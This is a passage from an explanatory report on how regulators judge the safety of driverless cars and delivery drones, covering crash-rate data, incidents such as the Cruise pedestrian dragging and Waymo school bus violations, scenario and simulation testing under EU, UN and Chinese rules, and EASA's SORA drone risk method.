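No federal rule requires companies to report how far their driverless cars travel. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a comparison, so outsiders can't calculate other companies' crash rates. IIHS found 53 Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024, ten of them possibly police-reportable. The monthly reports that NHTSA now requires from Zoox may eventually help outsiders estimate its crash rate.

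Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and started removing those employees from some cars in January 2026. Its early crashes are therefore weak evidence of how safely the cars drive without supervision. Tesla also had NHTSA withhold its descriptions of those crashes as confidential business information, so researchers could not apply IIHS's classification to them. The safety figures that Tesla promotes most are for its driver assistance system, which a human driver must supervise.

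In China, Baidu said in late 2025 that its Apollo Go robotaxis averaged one airbag deployment per roughly 10 million kilometers. That would be about 0.16 per million miles, a very good result. But unlike NHTSA, Chinese authorities do not publish records of individual crashes, and Baidu did not provide a matched human benchmark.

Crash types can be compared without mileage data. Jang compared them across all companies that report to NHTSA and found that driverless cars have relatively few single-vehicle crashes and few collisions while turning across oncoming traffic. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. This kind of analysis can show a fleet's weaknesses, but not whether it crashes more or less often than human drivers do. Selecting crashes by the operator listed can also mislead, because Waymo enters "none" for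 a driverless car and Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

### Problems that the averages missed

After the IIHS study came out, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association said people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by an isolated incident or a viral video, Smart Cities Dive reported. That is sensible for judging average risk, but a single incident can reveal a defect present in every car in the fleet.

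On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A week earlier, Cruise had reported that its cars had 65% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used other data and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. A crash count includes the October accident as one collision that another driver started, but the alarming part was the car's behavior afterwards, which any Cruise car might have repeated.

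California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It called the vehicles unsafe for the public and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The two disputed whether Cruise had shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out the dragging. Federal crash data depend on such reports, which the companies write themselves. Jang had a language model read the descriptions in the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7.

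American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In the fall of 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for one and then drove past, though no crashes resulted. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated its software on November 17, said the cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, and refused a request from Texas officials to suspend service in school districts. In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles for the software update, which it had already installed.

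The violations continued in January 2026, when a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly said no, and the car drove past (The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026)). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no enforcement power, had opened its own inquiry. Waymo's safety chief responded that no incident had involved a collision and that the company remained confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). Testing that claim would require knowing how often Waymo cars and human drivers encounter stopped school buses, which crash reports do not include.

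In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). If that is true, a later change, rather than the recall, may have fixed the problem.

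On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent. That evening the remote staff received more requests than they could answer promptly, and many cars sat in intersections at once and blocked traffic. Ordinary days had given no sign of this limit. Waymo suspended service until the next day. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which suggests that most managed without trouble.

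California's DMV and its Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, looked into the blackout but left Waymo's permits in place. The state's new immobilization reports should record such events, but federal crash reports seldom do. The federal reports also seldom record delays to emergency crews, such as when a Waymo blocked an ambulance for two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026 (The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026)).

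### How regulators use the record

If NHTSA finds a pattern in the reports, it can press for a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. The company designs the remedy, and the agency may take a year to start asking whether it was adequate, as the school bus case shows. States can act faster through their permits. For example, California stopped Cruise's driverless service three weeks after the accident.

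No regulator is known to have granted a first approval mainly because a fleet crashed less often than human drivers. This is partly because a fleet has no crash record until someone lets it operate. When the California DMV gave Cruise and Waymo deployment permits in September 2021, neither had driven enough miles in the state without a person on board for a meaningful comparison. Waymo drove only 70,000 such miles in San Francisco in all of 2022.

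Crash records matter more in decisions about whether a fleet can grow, but they don't settle those decisions either. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had objected, and its fire department had logged dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in its way. Later that month, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV had the company halve its fleet, and by the end of October Cruise had no driverless cars on the road.

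A record from one city could support a first approval in another. Waymo's injury crash rates range only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across five metropolitan areas, while the human benchmarks range from 1.95 to 6.71. This suggests that the system performs about equally well on quite different streets. But Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record would be little help to a regulator deciding whether to allow driverless cars in Minneapolis in January.

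## Scenario tests and simulation

A company can test how its car handles packed snow without waiting for winter, by staging the situation on a track or running it thousands of times in a simulator with slightly different speeds and distances. These scenario-based tests let engineers concentrate on dangerous situations that a fleet might encounter once in a million miles. The results depend heavily on which situations the engineers think of.

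### From a list of situations to a result

Testing a robotaxi built for a city center might go like this:

1. Describe the operational design domain (ODD), including the roads, junctions, weather and kinds of road users.
2. List the situations that could arise there. Engineers use crash records and recordings of ordinary traffic, and ask experts what else could go wrong.
3. Give each situation adjustable values, such as speeds, distances and road grip, and set a range for each.
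4. Choose combinations of values, either at regular steps, at random, or packed closely around the point where a crash becomes unavoidable.
5. Run most of them in simulation and some on a track or a public road.
6. Judge each run. A collision is the obvious failure, but a car can also fail by breaking a traffic rule or braking hard for no reason.

The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles lists examples for the second step. It pairs objects with events, such as a cyclist riding in the lane or a shopping cart rolling into it, and pairs many of the events with suitable responses. Manufacturers must also cover failures, including failures of any remote support the vehicle relies on. The ranges in the third step should include foreseeable values that nobody has yet recorded.

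Each adjustable value multiplies the number of runs. A situation with six such values and ten settings for each has a million combinations. At 20 seconds per run, testing them all takes about 5,600 hours of driving, which is practical on a bank of computers but not on a test track.

### A car cuts in ahead

Suppose an automated car is traveling at 90 km/h when a car doing 50 km/h moves into its lane ahead of it. The gap closes at 40 km/h, or 11.1 meters per second. Dividing the gap by this closing speed gives the time to collision, which is the time left before impact if neither car changes speed.

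The EU regulation sets a limit for this situation. Above it, the automated car has to avoid the crash. The limit works out as

T = *v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here *v* is the closing speed and β is the car's full braking, which the regulation takes to be 6 m/s². The car needs ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking and another τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. The formula halves τ because the brakes work at about half strength, on average, while the force builds up. In this example,

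T = 11.1/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 ≈ 1.18 seconds,

which corresponds to a gap of about 13 meters at the moment the other car is 30 centimeters into the lane. With a gap of 11.1 meters, or one second, the crash counts as unavoidable. Braking would still reduce the impact speed from 40 to about 17 km/h.

The regulation assumes much gentler braking of 2.4 m/s² for a shuttle with standing or unbelted passengers, since a hard stop could throw them to the floor. This raises the limit to 2.47 seconds, or 27 meters. Which collisions count as unavoidable therefore depends partly on a choice about whom to protect. For example, a shuttle can hit a car that cut in 20 meters ahead without failing the test, but a robotaxi can't.

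### The simulated drivers in UN Regulation 157

An older rule, UN Regulation 157, uses a simulated human driver to set the standard a system must meet. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways while a driver stays ready to take over. It came into force in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under the regulation in December 2021.

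The system must avoid any crash that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. The text from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle rules, offers two driver models as guidance. In the first, the driver notices a cut-in once the other car's center is 0.375 meters from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under two seconds.

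In the example above, this simulated driver needs about 2.18 seconds from first noticing the other car. The share of that time left when the car is 30 centimeters over the line depends on the car's sideways speed. The table assumes a 3.5-meter-wide lane and a 1.9-meter-wide car.

| Benchmark, at a closing speed of 40 km/h | Shortest avoidable time to collision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU limit, belted passengers | 1.18 seconds | 13 m |
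| EU limit, standing or unbelted passengers | 2.47 seconds | 27 m |
| First driver model, other car moving sideways at 1 m/s | 1.46 seconds | 16 m |
| First driver model, other car moving sideways at 2 m/s | 1.82 seconds | 20 m |

For belted passengers, the EU limit is stricter than the simulated human driver. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested whether both models drive like a competent and careful person. They took 38 real cut-ins in which American drivers had braked and narrowly avoided a crash, removed each driver's braking from the recording, and let each model respond instead. Without any response, 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a crash.

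The first model reacted in 34 cases. It braked later than the real driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second across all 34. It crashed three times, each time in a case involving a car moving sideways quickly. A person reacts faster to a sudden swerve, but the model's reaction time is fixed. The second model, which predicts the paths of both cars, never crashed. It braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the real drivers, and once reacted to a car two lanes away.

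The comparison somewhat favors the human drivers, because the sample consists of near-crashes and so excludes drivers who crashed. That probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events in the original search were crashes. The drivers were also young (two-thirds were under 35), and Olleja and colleagues think they were closer to average than to especially careful. If so, the first model is too lenient a benchmark, and an authority that relied on it could excuse crashes that ordinary drivers avoid. The second may be too strict, since meeting it could require a system to avoid crashes that no person could.

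### Who chooses the test values in the EU

Under the EU's 2022 regulation, the manufacturer declares the system's limits, and the approval authority then picks the combinations of speed, target and road curvature to test. Approval cannot rest on simulation alone, so the authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, except those outside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD).

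Some of the tests have numerical limits. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h or a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. If something hides the person from view, the car must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. It must also not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a manhole cover or a small branch, so a manufacturer can't pass the other tests with a car that brakes for everything. Tests in which another vehicle cuts in must include both avoidable and unavoidable collisions.

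The manufacturer must convince the authority by means other than testing that the vehicle stays under control in untested conditions. Under the regulation, the remaining risk counts as acceptable if the authority is satisfied with the documents, the audit and the tests, although nobody has measured that risk.

The choice of test object can weaken a test. The European Commission's 2026 amendment adds scenarios for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anyone or anything in its path. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in a parking space. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A car that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore pass with a larger dummy, unless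 the authority objects. The authority can do so because it sets the pass/fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios.

### Showing that a simulator is credible

A small error in a simulator can make a car pass a test in which the real car would crash. Suppose the simulated car starts braking 0.1 seconds sooner than the real one. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the real car gets 1.1 meters closer before it brakes. If the simulated car only just avoids hitting a vehicle that cuts in, the real car would hit it at about 13 km/h.

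The EU regulation therefore requires evidence about the simulator itself. The manufacturer has to:

- record every version of the simulator and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it
- check the code for errors and estimate the size of rounding and other numerical errors
- vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most
- run the same scenarios in the simulator and in reality, and compare measures such as detection rates, positions and the moment braking starts
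- document the training and experience of the people who validate and use the simulator

The authority will accept the simulator's results only within a specified set of conditions. For example, matching the real car's braking on dry asphalt does not show that a simulator is accurate on ice. If a simulator gives the software a perfect list of nearby objects, its results do not show whether the cameras would have detected them.

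The regulation sets no tolerance for how far simulation may differ from reality, so the manufacturer proposes one and justifies it for each purpose. The authority may question the simulator, but it may not substitute its own judgment for the manufacturer's on whether the team behind the simulator is competent.

Whether the simulated traffic reacts also matters. In the near-crash study, the other car kept to its recorded path whatever the model did. That is reasonable for a two-second maneuver, but not for a merge where two drivers negotiate for space. Reactive traffic is more realistic there, but the simulated people then need validating too.

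### The 2026 UN rules and China's standard

The UN's June 2026 rules on automated driving come in two sets, one for countries with type approval and one that countries with self-certification can also use. The second set requires simulation, track tests and real-road tests, according to the summary in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). Another UNECE document, also titled *ADS* (2026), lists amendments proposed the same month. These would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulator, and would clarify that the detailed provisions on confirmatory track tests apply when such tests are "conducted or required". Under the EU regulation, the authority always has to see some physical tests.

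Much of the interpretation is still unsettled. UNECE's working group has forwarded guidance on the rules for possible adoption in March 2027 (*Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). A separate group is working out how to allow wider use of virtual testing in UN vehicle rules. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility among the terms still to be agreed after that group's May 2026 workshop.

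In January 2026 China's delegate told the UN working party that China's regulation would build on the UN draft with "additional and more detailed provisions". China issued the regulation as a national standard, GB 44721-2026, on July 30, and it takes effect in July 2027. It covers cars and trucks that drive themselves, with or without a driver ready to take over, but not parking systems. An authority will assess the company's safety processes and documents, and third-party laboratories will run confirmatory tests in simulation, on closed courses and on roads, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). The benchmark is a "competent and attentive" human driver.

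The extra detail is uneven, at least in the draft. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), which relies on a machine translation, found that most of the few numerical criteria applied to systems with a driver on standby and that some came from UN Regulation 157. The requirements for cars that need no driver were shorter and more general. The greater risk of driverless cars would justify more detail, but numerical criteria are easier to write for staying in a highway lane than for everything a robotaxi does in a city.

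China may add a separate test of whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules. A draft went out for comment in September 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). A proposed road safety law would require vehicles to pass such a test before manufacturers could produce or import them. Traffic rules suit scenario tests because they already specify the correct behavior.

### How well scenario results predict driving on the road

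The most direct check would compare approval test results with later crash rates across many systems. No such study appears to be public, and too few systems are in service to support one, so the available evidence is narrower.

In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They simulated Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided the crash in all 52 runs where it replaced the driver who had started it. In the 39 runs where it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining runs, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

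Waymo's later road record fits this pattern, with a much smaller reduction in rear-end injury crashes than in injury crashes overall. The perfect score in the first group is weaker evidence, because many fatal crashes start with a driver who is drunk, speeding or running a red light, and software that does none of these things avoids those crashes almost by definition. A sample of crashes from human driving also omits failures that only software would cause, such as the Cruise car's attempt to pull over with a pedestrian underneath.

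A follow-up compared the software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in a small subset of the same crashes. The software avoided 75% of them and the driver model 62.5%. This is a fairer test than comparing the software with the people who crashed, but like Regulation 157, it relies on an accurate driver model.

In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues compared simulation with track tests, using a dummy pedestrian and a real car that ran Baidu's Apollo software. Of the 8 test runs marked unsafe in simulation, 5 (62.5%) were unsafe on the track, and of the 15 marked safe, 14 (93.3%) were safe. The one run wrongly marked safe matters most for approval, and with so few runs, the true share of such errors could be as high as 28%. The study supports using a simulator to choose track tests, but only weakly supports using it to replace them.

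To calculate a crash rate from simulation, engineers need to know how often each situation arises, even if the simulator is perfect. The EU regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. If dangerous cut-ins happen once in 100 hours and the manufacturer allots them a tenth of the total risk, the system must cause no more than one death per million such cut-ins. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three million runs without a fatal outcome, with speeds and gaps as varied as in real traffic. A few dozen successful track runs are too few to establish such a low failure rate, though they do show that the car can handle a cut-in.

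### Situations nobody listed

A manufacturer can report 100% scenario coverage, but that percentage covers only the scenarios on its own list. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Simulations limited to pedestrians at crosswalks would not have exposed this omission, no matter how many were run.

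The EU's list now includes pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, but a test with an ordinary pedestrian dummy could still miss the fault in Uber's software. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and discarded her earlier path each time. Rules written after an accident can miss faults in the same way. China's draft required a car to stop after a collision, according to Sidley. The Cruise car in San Francisco did stop but then dragged the pedestrian, so it would have passed a test that ended when it first stopped.

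One reply is to sample situations at random from recorded traffic instead of relying on experts' imagination. This also allows a rough estimate of what is missing, using a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next event is of a kind never seen before is about

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events recorded).

If a fleet records 100,000 unusual events and 200 kinds appear only once, about one in 500 later unusual events will be of a kind not yet recorded. The estimate holds only for the same roads and seasons, and it depends on how finely the engineers sort events into kinds. It does not measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

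Another reply is to have a program search for failures. An adversarial search repeatedly changes the simulated traffic and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a crash. In *Nature* in 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations, then corrected the results for how rare those situations are in real traffic. This let them estimate crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than by simulating ordinary driving. The method is very good at finding dangerous combinations of things the simulator contains, but it can't reveal that a car fails to stop for stopped school buses if the simulator has none.

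Some gaps in scenario tests will appear only when a vehicle first meets the situation on a public road. The company can then turn that situation into a new scenario and run it against every later release, which would at least keep a repaired fault from returning unnoticed. Finding a gap doesn't guarantee that the first fix will work, however, as Waymo's school bus violations continued after the company had identified the situation and changed the software.

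### Tuning to a known test

Manufacturers design for the tests they expect. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing cars into a barrier that overlapped only the front corner on the driver's side, and carmakers strengthened that corner. When the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, only one did equally well. The original test measured driver's-side protection correctly but had become a poor guide to the rest of the car.

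Software is easier to tune to a known test than hardware is. A company that knew a cut-in test would use a 40 km/h speed difference and a 15-meter gap could adjust its system until it passed, without making it any safer at 14 or 50 meters. The EU reduces this risk by letting the authority choose the values. China reduces it by using outside laboratories, although their freedom to choose values depends on the test standards they follow.

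The problem is harder in the United States, where the vehicle safety law strictly requires standards to be objective. Courts have read this to mean that a test must give the same result whoever runs it, and that manufacturers must be able to know in advance what will count as a pass. The requirement is fair, since companies certify their own cars, but it rules out secret tests and leaves little room for an examiner's judgment. NHTSA says its planned "national competency standards" will meet the requirement, and it is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND to gather data for the first federal performance standards for automated driving.

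NHTSA can publish test conditions as ranges instead of single values. Its standard for automatic emergency braking already requires cars to avoid a collision at any speed within a stated range, and the agency can pick the speed when it checks. A similar rule for cut-ins would make it pointless to tune a car for one gap between vehicles. The rule would not cover other situations, such as the smoky fire scene that a Zoox robotaxi drove into, and NHTSA would have to go through public rulemaking to add a standard for them.

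## Limits on where a machine may operate: drones

A drone that falls into an empty field harms nobody, so a regulator can accept a fairly unreliable drone over empty fields and ask for stronger evidence before it flies over a town.

### The chance that a crash hits someone

Take again the suburb of 1,000 people per square kilometer from the Matternet M2 example, and a drone that hits anyone within 10 square meters, or 0.00001 square kilometers. The average crash hits

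0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.01 people,

or one person per 100 crashes. A drone that crashes once per 10,000 flight hours therefore hits someone about once in 100 × 10,000 = 1 million flight hours.

If a regulator treats that as the limit, the crash rate it can tolerate depends on the number of people below. The last column uses the rule of three to show how long the drone would have to fly without a crash to demonstrate that rate.

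| People per square kilometer | People hit per crash | Tolerable crash rate | Crash-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | One per 100 hours | 300 |
| 100 | 0.001 | One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | One per 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | One per 500,000 hours | 1.5 million |

A tenfold error in the crash rate, the impact area or the density changes the risk estimate tenfold. The impact area is probably the least worrying of the three, because EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, models it on the crash of a fixed-wing aircraft, which covers more ground than crashes of other kinds of aircraft. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022), a study of flights over Seoul, cites a death rate of 8–10% for people hit by a 1.1-kilogram drone falling from 20 meters. For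 a drone that light, counting every person hit as a death overstates the deaths about tenfold.

The population density is less certain, since a park can be empty at dawn and hold thousands of people by noon. The calculation also assumes that the drone is no more likely to crash where people are, but a delivery drone takes off near a shop and descends near a home. If it mostly fails at those moments, the density along the rest of the route is a poor guide to the risk. The crash rate may be the least reliable number, because nobody has to measure it at the lower levels of the European system.

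### The European method, step by step

Operators in the EU's middle category of drone flights usually assess their risk with SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which an international group of aviation authorities developed. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the current European version, SORA 2.5. This version aims for fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. SORA's developers chose this figure so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do.

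For example, a drone 2.5 meters across, with a top speed of 30 meters per second, might deliver parcels over a suburb of 4,000 people per square kilometer. The operator first describes the flight and draws three zones. The drone normally stays in the first zone. If it strays into the second, which surrounds the first, the crew can still bring it back. If they fail, it should come down in the third, a strip of ground.

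Next the operator looks up the ground risk class in a table of drone sizes, speeds and population densities. The suburban flight is in class 6. The same drone would be in class 3 over land with fewer than five people per square kilometer, and in class 1 if the operator kept all bystanders out. The operator has to use the population density of the densest part of the route and the drone's top speed, even if the planned flight is slower, because a drone that is out of control may fly faster than planned.

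The operator can then claim credits, each point of which stands for roughly a tenfold cut in risk:

- one or two points if buildings shelter most of the people below
- one or two for restrictions on the flight, such as flying at night when fewer people are about
- one for observers who watch the ground
- one or two for a parachute or another way to soften the impact

With one point for roofs and one for a parachute, the suburban flight drops to class 4.

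The air risk class, from a to d, reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. In class a, which includes parts of northern Sweden, crewed aircraft are so rare that the drone needs no means of avoiding them. In class b it needs a basic means of avoidance, and at low heights a quick descent is usually enough. Observers who watch the sky are an alternative, but EASA assumes that they can't spot an aircraft more than about 3.7 kilometers away. A helicopter and a drone approaching each other at 90 meters per second would cover that distance in 41 seconds, and warning the pilot may take up to 15 seconds.

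The two classes together give the assurance level, from I to VI:

| Air risk class | Final ground risk class 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

If the suburb's airspace is in class b, the flight is at level III. The method doesn't cover operations above ground risk class 7, so the operator has to change the plan or operate under the EU's highest category.

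A limit on location helps only if the drone stays within it, so the operator must also consider the surrounding area that a runaway drone could reach. For this drone, that area extends 5.4 kilometers, the distance it covers in three minutes at top speed. In EASA's example of a drone with these dimensions, basic containment is enough at level III if the surrounding area averages under 50,000 people per square kilometer and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometer. At level II, the operator would need stronger containment in the same surroundings, because authorities assume that a level II drone goes out of control more often.

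### What each level demands

Finally, the operator shows that it meets up to 17 safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link and bad weather. The loss-of-control rates below follow the rule in *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a technical document on runaway drones.

| Assurance level | Assumed rate of losing control | Objectives the operator must show it meets | Usual evidence about the drone's design |
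|---|---|---|---|
| I | Under one per 10 hours | 8 | Designer's declaration |
| II | Under one per 100 hours | 11 | Designer's declaration |
| III | Under one per 1,000 hours | 16 | Designer's declaration |
| IV | Under one per 10,000 hours | 17 | EASA design verification report |
| V | Under one per 100,000 hours | 17 | EASA type certificate |
| VI | Under one per million hours | 17 | EASA type certificate |

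Each objective also gets more scrutiny as robustness rises. At low robustness, the operator declares that it meets the objective. At medium robustness, the operator must also point to its evidence, and must submit that evidence unless it used a method that EASA has published. At high robustness, the authority or a body it has chosen verifies the evidence before the flights begin, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

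Without the credits, the suburban flight would be at level V, where the drone needs a type certificate and should lose control less than once in 100,000 hours. The credits allow the authority to accept the designer's declaration instead, and the assumed rate of losing control is then a hundred times higher. Much of the safety then depends on the parachute, but EASA itself has to verify the parachute's design only if the operator claims two points for it. In May 2019 a Swiss Post delivery drone crashed near a group of kindergarten children in Zurich, but nobody was hurt. Its parachute had opened, but the line connecting it to the drone was cut.

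The loss-of-control rates are also assumptions behind the method. EASA describes the assurance level as "not quantitative", so an authority approving the suburban flight must find that the operator has met the objectives at the right level of scrutiny, but not that the drone loses control less than once in 1,000 hours. The FAA's durability and reliability testing of the Matternet M2 came closer to measuring such a rate.

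### The American path

The FAA's standing rules cover drones under 55 pounds that stay within sight of the pilot. To fly farther, an operator has needed a waiver or an exemption, and the FAA can grant a waiver only if it finds that the flight can be conducted safely under the waiver's terms. In November 2026, for example, the agency allowed Skyways to fly its V2 drone out of sight from a Shell site in Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*). Few people are on the water below such a route, but helicopters also fly to the platforms.

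Companies that deliver other people's goods for pay beyond the pilot's sight also need an air carrier certificate, the kind small charter airlines hold. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, received the first for drones in 2019, and UPS, Amazon and Zipline followed. The FAA examines the company's procedures, training and maintenance. The certificate doesn't cover the drone's design, so the drone also needs a type certificate, like the M2's, or an exemption. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, calls this a "patchwork" that has made it hard to expand.

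In August 2025 the FAA proposed to replace much of it with a general rule, Part 108. On December 3, 2026 the final version was still under White House review, where it had been since July 10, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The law sets a deadline of December 7. An executive order had set an earlier one, in April, which the agency missed (DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025)). The final rule may differ from the proposal, under which:

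- Operators would need a permit for lower-risk flights and a certificate for riskier ones.
- Five categories of population density would bring tighter restrictions as density rises, and nobody could fly over large open-air gatherings such as concerts (Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*).
- Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards the FAA has approved, and the agency would accept the design on that basis instead of issuing a type certificate (Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*).

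The manufacturer would also set the drone's limits on speed, weather and range, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and some drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds. Europe is stricter with large aircraft. An eight-meter-wide drone flying over the suburb in the example would start in ground risk class 7, where it needs a type certificate unless the operator earns enough credits.

### Accidents in drone delivery

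Zipline, which began by delivering blood in Rwanda, says its drones passed 100 million miles in 2025 without seriously injuring anyone. At about 60 miles per hour, that is some 1.7 million flight hours. By the rule of three, that many hours without a death rules out only rates above about 1.8 deaths per million hours, nearly twice SORA's limit. The record is one of the longest in the industry and is quite consistent with the European target, but it is too short to confirm that the drones meet it. Many of the miles were also flown on long routes in Rwanda and Ghana, so they are weaker evidence for the safety of short flights between American shops and back yards.

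Amazon's drones have crashed several times. In December 2024, two crashed in light rain at its test site in Oregon after a software change made their height sensors more prone to false readings. In October 2025, two more hit the same construction crane in Arizona within minutes of each other. Nobody was seriously hurt in these crashes. Amazon doesn't publish its flight hours, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. The paired crashes show that drones running the same software can fail together, whereas SORA uses an average rate per hour.

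A count of deaths and injuries leaves out other harm. In 2022 a Wing drone landed on a power line in Brisbane and cut off electricity to about 2,000 customers. SORA does not cover damage to infrastructure, which it leaves to a separate assessment.

### Maps that miss crowds

Census maps record where people live, and EASA acknowledges that they typically show commercial, recreational and industrial areas as unpopulated. If a map shows a shopping district as empty when it holds 4,000 people per square kilometer at midday, the drone in the example is assigned ground risk class 3 instead of 6. With air risk b and no credits, this puts it at level II instead of V, so it needs only a declaration when it should have a type certificate.

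Under EASA's approach, authorities can assign a realistic high population density to areas where the number of people varies. An operator who shows that the place is nearly empty at the time of the flight can then claim extra credit. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the operator. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* shows that such proof is feasible, since it used hourly counts of the people actually present in Seoul. Operators must also check for scheduled outdoor gatherings nearby, but they would still miss a crowd that forms without notice, for instance around a traffic accident.

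Maps can also overstate the risk. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* reports that FlyingBasket, a drone operator, found that very detailed maps do this. An operator has to use the highest population density on its route, and four people in a house on a 10-by-10-meter square amount to 40,000 per square kilometer. Spread over a 200-by-200-meter square, the same four people amount to 100 per square kilometer. For flights up to about 150 meters high, EASA recommends that authorities designate maps with the larger squares, or smooth a finer map to match.

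### Collisions with crewed aircraft

Flying a drone over empty land does not protect the pilots of low-flying aircraft such as crop dusters, so SORA sets separate targets for mid-air collisions. The targets are fewer than one collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mainly responsible for keeping their aircraft apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them. Showing through flights alone that drones meet even the first target would take 30 million hours without a collision.

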